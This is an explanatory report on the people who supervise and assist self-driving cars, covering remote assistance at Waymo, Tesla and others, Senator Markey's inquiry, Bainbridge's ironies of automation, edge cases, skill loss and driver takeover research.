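# Human intervention in automated systems: hard cases, operator stress and accountability in self-driving cars

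## The jobs people still do in self-driving systems

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software can do all the driving for at least part of a trip. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading provider in the United States, and its competitors include Tesla and Zoox. People still work in all of these systems. Some sit in the car and watch it drive, while others sit at desks, sometimes on another continent, and help when the software cannot decide what to do next. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop, an arrangement in which a machine does most of the work but depends at certain points on a person's judgment, approval or action. An operator is anyone whose job or legal duty is to supervise, advise or take over from an automated vehicle. Driverless trucks have operators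 too. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the people who assist Aurora's trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

Workers at a remote center in Las Vegas help robotaxis run by the company Motional when they get stuck. In a March 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating such work, Motional's Samuel Wempe gave the example of a robotaxi that reaches a crowded pickup area with unusual traffic controls. The software recognizes that the scene is out of the ordinary, stops the car and sends the center a request with its own proposed plan. A worker looks through the car's outside cameras and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The software checks the car's surroundings again and moves only if it finds the way clear. The worker never steers or brakes the car. If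 none of this works, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it.

Riders can also ask for help. In a Tesla, a remote worker answers over two-way audio.

### What the software does, and where it stops

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field's vocabulary, much of which comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to what is on the road, and planning maneuvers. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a system is designed for. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole dynamic driving task within those conditions.

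SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a driver must constantly watch the road and correct mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when it requests this. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person. If it cannot or should not continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state, perhaps on the shoulder.

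A Level 4 car can in principle always stop by itself, but starting again is harder. Hans and Walter (2025) point out in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that the software can often resume driving without help, though some situations leave the car stranded until a person steps in. Remote staff exist largely to handle those situations.

Brand names make it hard to tell levels of automation apart. Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature requires constant human supervision in owners' cars, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, while Tesla's driverless robotaxis use an unsupervised version with the same name.

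### Six roles

The table shows how companies organized this work in 2026. The entries for remote and crash-response staff come mainly from the companies' letters to Markey.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can command | How long they have | Is the vehicle moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising a Level 2 system | The road, directly | Steering, brakes and accelerator at any moment | No guaranteed warning; the driver has to spot the error | Yes |
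| Fallback user at Level 3 | A takeover request, then the road | All the controls, after the takeover | Seconds from the request | Yes |
| Safety driver | The road, from the driver's seat of a test car | All the controls at any moment | An instant, often without warning | Yes |
| Remote assistant | Camera views and, at some companies, the software's proposed plan | Answers, approvals, suggested paths; at Tesla also short nudges, door locks and reboots | At Waymo, seconds on average from request to answer | At Motional, usually stopped or very slow; at Waymo the software keeps control while it waits |
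| Remote driver | Video that arrives with a delay | Steering, brakes and accelerator | Continuous, in real time | Yes; at Tesla, up to 10 mph |
| Crash-response staff (at Waymo) | Sensor logs, photographs, police reports | Contact with riders and police, towing; in rare cases a 2 mph move onto the shoulder | No driving deadline: the software is meant to pull over with or without them | Pulling over or stopped |

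One person can hold more than one of these roles. At Tesla, a remote assistant who sends a suggestion may be working as a remote driver minutes later.

Waymo still puts a safety driver in every car it tests in Philadelphia. These drivers keep their hands off the wheel during autonomous testing but must be ready to grab it, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026). They can be hard to see from outside the car. In September a local driver photographed a Waymo that appeared to be empty, and the state transportation department told the company to investigate. Waymo reviewed about two dozen passes its cars had made near the intersection where the photo was taken and said that every car had a person behind the wheel.

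### Who does the remote work

The replies to Markey allow a rough map of the remote workforce.

| Company | Where its remote assistants work | How many | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 on duty at any time | Answer questions, suggest paths |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | No figure | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it, drive it at low speed |
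| Zoox | Several US centers | No figure | Assess a scene, suggest a path |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No figure | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | "Relatively small" | Approve or suggest choices outside the car's pre-approved behavior |
| Nuro | US centers | No figure | Give limited, structured input |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No figure | Give information or advice |

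Waymo's is the only workforce for which a figure is available. Its 70 or so assistants served about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, roughly one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines. More complex emergencies go to an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, police, riders and tow trucks. The team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a high-speed road. Waymo said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

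Waymo said it had 70 assistants on duty at one time, but Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gives 70 as the number it employs. Waymo must employ more than that, because its service runs day and night in shifts. The count also dates from February, and Jalopnik still had no newer one in September, when the fleet had passed 3,800 vehicles. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that Waymo suspended freeway service in all its US markets in November, after California barred it from state freeways. The 2 mph tool is therefore much less useful for now.

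Tesla gives its remote staff the most power, letting them control the car directly. They may do so only as a last resort, when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the system then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that a remote driver can get a car out of an awkward spot without waiting for a field worker or a first responder.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its cars as a last resort. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek, counts five crashes with a remote human in control among 36 incident reports. In one, a remote driver in Dallas tried to squeeze a car between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and touched the SUV at well under 1 mph. The fastest of the five with a reported speed was a collision with a construction barrier at about 9 mph. Nobody was hurt in any of them.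 It is hard to judge from these crashes how risky remote driving is, because Tesla does not publish how often its staff do it.

The biggest change at Tesla has been the number of people in the cars. The Austin service opened in June 2025 with safety operators on board, and Tesla removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, which relays TechCrunch. The removal was probably more gradual than that date suggests. In late August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that the fleet now seemed to be running without supervision, after slow progress. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still drive Tesla's ride-hailing cars because the company lacks the permits to carry passengers without a human driver.

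Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over and any human help with the driving has to come from outside the car. It began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on November 19, according to *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), from Teslarati, a site for Tesla enthusiasts. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in mid-November and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders, but the count gives some idea of how many cars Tesla's staff in Austin and Palo Alto may have to support. Tesla has not disclosed the size of that staff.

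### Senator Markey's investigation

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the seven companies on February 3, 2026. A day later, at a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* recounts. From the companies' replies Markey's office drew five findings:

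1. Every company refused to disclose how often its remote assistants intervene.
2. Only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas.
3. Only Waymo has a substantial share of assistants without a US driver's license. Its staff in the Philippines must hold a Philippine one.
4. Communication delays varied widely between companies, and no federal standard sets a limit.
5. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, which Markey's office doubts because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

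The first finding matters most for understanding the job, and some of the companies' excuses are better than others. May Mobility argued that the numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests is irrelevant because its software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. That is a fair reason not to read too much into the count, but it doesn't justify withholding the share of sessions in which a person's input changes the car's driving plan, which Markey had also requested and Waymo called a trade secret.

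Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, which it credits to better lane-changing and avoidance. These figures give some indication of which problems still reach a person, but not how many, because a share can fall while the total rises. Motional's cars also typically run with a person on board, according to Markey's office, so its experience may not apply to empty vehicles.

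Waymo has a partial answer to the second and third findings. Its Philippine staff do not handle the most complex emergencies, and the company says it trains them on local road rules. Markey's office replies that a foreign license is no substitute for passing a US driving exam. More generally, the office objects that each company has set its own rules. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate, and said he was working on legislation. In July NHTSA opened a docket to update its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, with remote assistance among the topics, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

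### Advising or driving

The companies use different names for these workers. Waymo calls them "agents," Aurora "specialists" and Zoox "tacticians." Motional told Markey that it has no remote assistance operators, only "Remote Vehicle Assistance." The words matter because six of the seven companies insist that nobody drives their vehicles remotely.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) argues that remote assistants advise the software but don't control the car. In Waymo's account, an assistant waits for the software to request help, supplies a piece of information, and moves on to a request from another car. The software handles braking and collision avoidance throughout, and it can reject the advice. Waymo cites a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

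Markey's office finds the distinction much less reassuring. It grants that most remote assistants do not steer or brake, but argues that they still hold significant power over the vehicle. A person who picks the path the software follows has shaped the driving. The office also argues that a car that often needs remote guidance is less autonomous than its maker claims.

SAE's definitions do not settle where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins. J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven" provision of information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation that its system cannot manage. Remote driving is the real-time performance of "part or all" of the driving task. But that task includes recognizing objects and planning maneuvers, and remote assistants help with both. Waymo also uses "remote assistance" more loosely than SAE does, since its software also sends requests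 when it could confidently proceed alone.

Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle's system processes the person's input. Hans and Walter similarly describe remote assistance as a person's input replacing what the software perceives, while the software still does the driving. They consider remote driving more capable than remote assistance in changing traffic, though Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.

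Some actions don't fit either category well. Shi and colleagues cite researchers who have proposed a third, "remote intervention," for cases where a person overrides the software without steering, for example by ordering a safe stop. Tesla's short nudges and Waymo's 2 mph tool are borderline cases.

In 2025 the independent certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program and, according to Waymo, confirmed that its practices matched an industry definition of remote assistance. An industry consortium wrote that definition, and Aurora, another self-driving company, says it led the effort.

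## Why the cases left to people are the hard ones

Safety drivers, fallback users and remote assistants have different jobs, but all of them must act when the software reaches its limits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this position is so difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process plants and included some examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automated plants to depend less on people, but ended up depending on them for the hardest work.

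### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to automate as much of the work as possible, but can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators get everything else, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks." She noted that designers may give little thought to supporting the people who have to do them.

The operator has to check that the automation is working and take over if it isn't. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator becomes more like the beginner. In an emergency, he may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

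The operator also needs to understand the plant well enough to work out a response to a new problem. People build that understanding by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily the more they use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

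Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from automation immediately can't do that. A remote assistant who opens the camera view of a stopped car is in much the same position, because they weren't watching as the car came down the street.

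An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual. After these losses, the operator is likely to have less skill, as well as more to do.

Checking the automation is no easier. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it works properly. A person cannot verify a computer's fast decisions one by one, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People also stop paying close attention when almost nothing happens.

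Training can only partly prepare operators, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't anticipated. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also noticed that operators who deal with alarms all day stay in practice. The most reliable systems rarely need intervention, so they may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge's five-page paper supports these points with argument rather than an experiment, and she did not think they applied equally everywhere. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended that the system shut itself down. An aircraft in flight can't do that, but a Level 4 car usually can, by bringing itself to a minimal risk condition. She also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. By that standard, a remote assistant helping a parked car is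 in a much better position than a driver with seconds to take over. An assistant helping a car that has stopped in a busy lane is somewhere in between.

### Later assessments

Researchers who returned to *Ironies of Automation* decades later mostly found that the problems remained. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed the paper alongside the accident record in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. He found the ironies unresolved but accidents rarer. The United States had two or three major air transport accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote the original paper, but by the time of Strauch's review it had gone four years without a fatal commercial jet accident. He credited better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including systems that warn pilots about terrain ahead. *The ironies of automation still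 going strong at 30* used case studies in three fields and similarly found that the ironies persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

These findings are compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which was about how hard the operator's job becomes, not the total number of accidents. Strauch was less comfortable about cars, because most of the research had studied highly trained people such as pilots and plant operators, and ordinary drivers have nothing like that training.

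*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It warns that people who use agents from the start may never develop the expertise they would need to step in. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

### What makes a case hard for a machine

The designers Bainbridge described could not automate what they could not specify. Self-driving software has a related problem, because it learns much of what it does from examples, and the examples don't cover everything. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as something that is missing from the software's training data or under-represented in it. A situation can be an edge case even if people find it ordinary, as rain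 is for a car whose developers collected data only on sunny days. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

The more difficult edge cases involve nothing unfamiliar at all. Koopman's example is the stop sign, an object that any self-driving car will have seen many times in training:

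| Where the stop sign is | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| On a fixed post, with a pedestrian's hand resting on it | Stop, let the pedestrian cross if that seems to be the intention, then go |
| On a pole that a construction worker is holding | Stop, and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow" |
| Extended from the side of a school bus | Stop, and stay stopped |
| Folded back against the school bus | Disregard it |

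After detecting the sign, the car has the harder task of working out whether the pole is fixed in the ground, whether the person beside it is a worker, and whether there is a construction zone, which might be around a corner. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, describes this as context that changes the required action. People also get it wrong. A remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus.

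Developers can add training data for each edge case they find, but this may not help much if there are too many kinds. Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and whose maker tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers will see every kind about ten times and may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they will see only about 1% of them. Fixing that 1% improves the car from one surprise every million miles to one every 1.01 million. Nobody has counted the kinds of surprise on real roads, but Koopman suspects that real roads are more like the second case.

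Software also has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman thinks this is far from solved. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations that its training did not cover, so in some hard cases the car drives on without alerting a person.

Under Koopman's definition, any mistake by the car is an edge case unless a part has failed. This makes the term useful for explaining a failure afterward but much less useful for predicting which situations will cause the next one.

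### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on the person's job. A driver meets 1,000,000 situations, 100 of them hard, and gets 1 in 10 of the hard ones and 1 in 100,000 of the routine ones wrong. An automated system then takes over most of the work. It makes one error per million routine cases, fails to recognize five of the hard cases, and gets half of those five wrong. It refers the other 95 hard cases to a person, along with 900 routine ones.

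| | Decisions | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver alone** | | |
| Routine cases | 999,900 | 10 |
| Hard cases | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| **With automation** | | |
| Routine cases the software keeps | 999,000 | 1 |
| Hard cases the software misses | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard cases referred to the person | 95 | 9.5 |
| Routine cases referred to the person | 900 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 13 |

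Automation has cut the errors by about a third, but the person's error rate has risen from 0.002% per decision to about 0.96%, nearly 500 times as high. The person now makes about 73% of the remaining errors. Their error rate has risen only because the mix of cases has changed, and they are exactly as good at both kinds of case as before.

A company that judges its operators only by its logs could conclude that they are careless and its software is excellent, even though it has given the operators almost all the difficult work.

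The example also leaves out Bainbridge's points about skill. If the person got worse at the hard cases, erring on 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 10, the total would rise to about 22.5 errors, more than the driver made alone. In this example, a fairly modest loss of skill, to an error rate of roughly 17% on the hard cases, would cancel the whole safety benefit of the automation.

### Do people lose the skill?

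The best-known evidence comes from aviation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two practiced even occasionally with both the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot how to steer switched off.

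The 16 pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, though they were somewhat rusty. They did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. None had recently practiced navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer's help, and only one completed that exercise without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

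Pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made some instruments give false readings. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't work out what. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. With false airspeed readings, 15 let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

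Pilots who had practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures, a concern similar to Bainbridge's warning about simulators.

The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep the skill if they follow along while the automation flies, and lose it otherwise. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because it tested each pilot on one day, with no earlier score for comparison, and some pilots may be less attentive than others with or without automation.

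The reassuring result about manual control may not hold everywhere either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of airline pilots that, according to its title, found that automation erodes their fine-motor flying skills. It also cites research in several hospitals on whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings assume pilots first learned to fly by hand properly.

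Evidence from driving is weaker. Strauch cites simulator experiments in which drivers of highly automated cars, including those who already had experience with the technology, took longer to brake for an unexpected hazard than people driving manually. These experiments measured how people respond while automation is on. To measure skill loss, researchers would need to follow drivers for months or years and test them with the automation off. Without that evidence, we can reasonably expect drivers to lose some skill, particularly judgment, but we cannot say how much.

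A remote assistant who answers requests from a whole fleet probably sees more blocked lanes and odd road closures than any ordinary driver, and by Bainbridge's reasoning that should keep the assistant in practice. But the assistant does not follow each scene continuously, and Koopman estimates that catching up could take tens of seconds or longer.

### Trivial requests

Much of the work that reaches people is not hard, and it would be misleading to describe remote assistants as spending their days on emergencies. For example, someone may have to check whether a cabin is clean, and Waymo's software also requests help in situations where it could confidently proceed alone.

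The worked example already allows for this, since about nine in ten of its referrals are routine. If the software became more cautious and referred 9,900 routine cases instead of 900, the person's error rate per decision would fall to about 0.1%, but the person would still make almost exactly the same number of errors on the same 95 hard cases.

Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, notes that requesting help more often than necessary takes more staff and can delay trips. But if a company presses its engineers to reduce the number of requests, its cars may fail to request help when they need it. He considers this more dangerous than requesting help too often.

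A more serious problem for the thesis is that a case can be hard for software but easy for a person. Most people understand immediately what a construction worker with a stop sign wants. If the person in the example got only 1 in 1,000 of the referred hard cases wrong, total errors would fall below 4 and the person would make about 3% of them. The thesis therefore depends on how often the cases that are hard for software are also hard for people.

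The cases that are hard for software probably overlap quite a lot with those that are hard for people. Some scenes, such as a flooded road or the aftermath of a crash, are difficult for anyone. Others would be easy for a person on the spot but are hard through a camera. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the car. A remote assistant might need to review what happened before the request to tell which. The share of Motional's remote interactions that involve stationary obstacles has fallen steeply, which suggests that software takes over the simpler problems first, though it doesn't show how hard the remaining ones are.

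### Whether automated fleets are safer anyway

Even if the person's job gets harder, the whole system may get safer, as it does in the worked example. The evidence for this is strongest for Waymo.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes with benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

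Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo uses the same methods as in its peer-reviewed papers, but it lists no peer-reviewed paper that covers these newer miles.

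*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, it becomes a smaller share of the crashes that remain. In Waymo's newer figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. Automation has changed the mix of crashes as well as their number, as it has with the cases referred to people.

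The comparison has several limits:

- It covers surface streets and excludes freeways, and the cities involved have no appreciable snowfall.
- It relies on a national estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and the true share may vary by city.
- It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.
- The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo beats a sober, attentive driver in a new one.

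Insurance data help with the question of older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's property-damage claims were 86% lower and its bodily-injury claims 90% lower than those for the latest generation of human-driven cars. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those measured against all drivers. Work of this kind is not fully independent, because Waymo collaborated on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

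The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that Waymo's crash involvement was 68% lower over about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers had to estimate which crashes were serious enough for a police report. They examined 736 crashes involving several companies and counted only 22% of them. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's injury figures, but it also covers less severe crashes.

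Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's service crashes much less often than human drivers do on average on the streets where it operates. They do not measure how well its software would do without remote assistants, or how often the assistants make mistakes. Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes in which its car made contact with something, so it misses any wrong answer from an assistant that didn't lead to a collision.

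## Watching the road and taking over in seconds

Most people who supervise automated driving are ordinary drivers in their own cars. Level 2 drivers often get no warning when the car makes a mistake, so they may not notice a problem at all. Safety drivers in test cars have the same job but are paid for it. Level 3 drivers may be reading or watching a video until the car requests help, and they may not be ready to take over in time.

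### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He built a clock with a blank face and a single pointer that moved in small, regular steps. About a dozen times every half hour the pointer took a double step, and the person watching had to press a key. People watched the clock for up to two hours and missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

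Supervising a self-driving system is in some ways harder than Mackworth's clock test. His volunteers got a signal every few minutes and knew exactly what it looked like. Someone using a good Level 2 system may go weeks without seeing it make a serious error, and the error could be almost anything. But a road is more interesting than a blank clock face, and most trips are shorter than the two-hour test. The clock test is good evidence that attention fades, but its miss rates are not a reliable estimate of how often drivers will miss errors.

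Signal detection theory helps explain why people miss failures. It treats a watcher as someone who must decide whether noisy evidence is strong enough to act on. A car drifting slightly toward the lane marking might be about to leave its lane or making a normal correction. Sensitivity is how well the driver can tell failures from normal driving. The response criterion is how much evidence the driver needs before stepping in. A driver can miss a failure because it looks like normal driving or because the driver is reluctant to act.

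Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real failures on which the driver acts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of uneventful moments at which the driver intervenes needlessly. If z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means a person is better at telling signals from noise, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to act. Researchers have found that d′ can fall and c can rise when people watch for a long time, and how much each changes depends on the task.

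### Why a better system is harder to supervise

The theory also explains why failures become harder to catch as they become rarer. If failures occur at a proportion p of moments, the best policy is to intervene when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a failure as under normal driving, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless intervention)/(cost of a missed failure).

As p falls, β rises, so a sensible driver should demand stronger evidence before grabbing the wheel from a reliable system.

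In this example, which uses invented numbers, a driver has a very good sensitivity of 3, and missing a failure is 100 times as bad as intervening needlessly. The table compares a poor system with one that is 100 times as reliable.

| | Failure at 1 in 100 moments | Failure at 1 in 10,000 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Best value of β | About 1 | About 100 |
| Failures the driver catches | 93% | 49% |
| Uneventful moments with a needless intervention | 7% | 0.1% |
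| Failures missed per million moments | About 660 | About 51 |

The driver's eyesight and concentration are the same in both columns. With the better system, the driver misses half the failures because most things that look like a failure are false alarms. Total misses fall only by a factor of about 13, although the system is 100 times as reliable. The better system is still clearly safer, but a company that relies on the driver as a backup has a much weaker one.

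The result depends on how the driver weighs missed failures against needless interventions. If he treated a missed failure as 10,000 times as bad, he would still catch 93% of failures on the more reliable system. But he would also intervene needlessly at about 7% of moments, often enough that he might as well drive the car himself.

So even a perfectly rational driver who never looked away would miss a larger share of a better system's failures, and real drivers do look away. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation complacency, which is poor checking of an automated system that a person trusts. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automation for attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

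This suggests that complacency is more a way of dividing attention than a form of laziness. A person with two jobs, one of which rarely needs them, will reasonably spend more time on the other. For a pilot, the other job might be a radio call. For a driver in a Level 2 car, it might be a text message, which is much harder to defend, but the habit is reinforced in the same way each time the car carries on safely.

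A presentation published by NASA describes a trade-off in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The presentation links this trade-off to the operator's loss of situation awareness, which is the understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It proposes making the automation more transparent to soften the trade-off.

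### Where drivers look

Researchers can measure where drivers look but can't directly measure what they notice. Morando and colleagues (2021) analyzed 290 occasions on which Tesla owners switched off Autopilot, a Level 2 system, during everyday driving. Before switching it off, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did after returning to manual driving, and they didn't make up for it with longer looks ahead.

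The study compares two periods around the same event, so drivers may have switched Autopilot off when the road became more demanding and would have looked up anyway. It also can't show that looking away caused any crashes, but it does show that drivers relaxed on real roads in cars they knew, which is hard to establish in a laboratory. Professionals look away too, as an Uber safety driver did before her test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

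Watching the road may not be enough to ensure that a driver takes over in time. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle (a stationary car or a bag) and did not avoid it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminded them during the drive to keep watching. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

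These drivers had apparently seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had a strict criterion for intervening more than poor sensitivity to the hazard. A gaze-tracking camera would not catch this, because the drivers were looking where they should. Telling drivers to pay more attention doesn't help much either, and constant monitoring is tiring.

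### From the warning to the first action

A Level 3 system is supposed to solve the detection problem by recognizing its own limits and issuing a takeover request, typically a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The driver must notice the request, look up, put down whatever they are holding and get their hands and feet to the controls. They also have to understand the scene, choose what to do and do it. These steps overlap, so a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what prompted the request.

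Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from the emergency itself if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate action. A simulator can record this automatically, but the driver may start to brake or steer before understanding the scene.

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the best-known experiments on taking over from an automated car. In a moving BMW simulator with a 180-degree view, 32 BMW employees rode in an automated car at 120 km/h (75 mph) on a three-lane freeway while doing a visually demanding task, half of them on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the center console. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help.

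After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and the other half had 7. They could stop or move into the middle lane, which was always empty, though they had to check that it was. A separate group drove the same route manually, without any warning sound.

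| | Automated, 5 seconds | Automated, 7 seconds | Manual, 5 seconds | Manual, 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analyzed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | Not given | Not given |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | Not given | Not given |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The peak acceleration includes braking and swerving, and a high figure means a violent maneuver that uses up much of the tires' grip. Drivers who had to take over from automation reached two to three times the peak acceleration of the manual drivers. Most of them braked, which Gold and colleagues interpret as a way to gain time. In the 5-second group, three drivers were overwhelmed and stopped fully when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of either automated group looked over their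 shoulder before changing lanes, so some of them could have hit a car in the middle lane if one had been in their blind spot.

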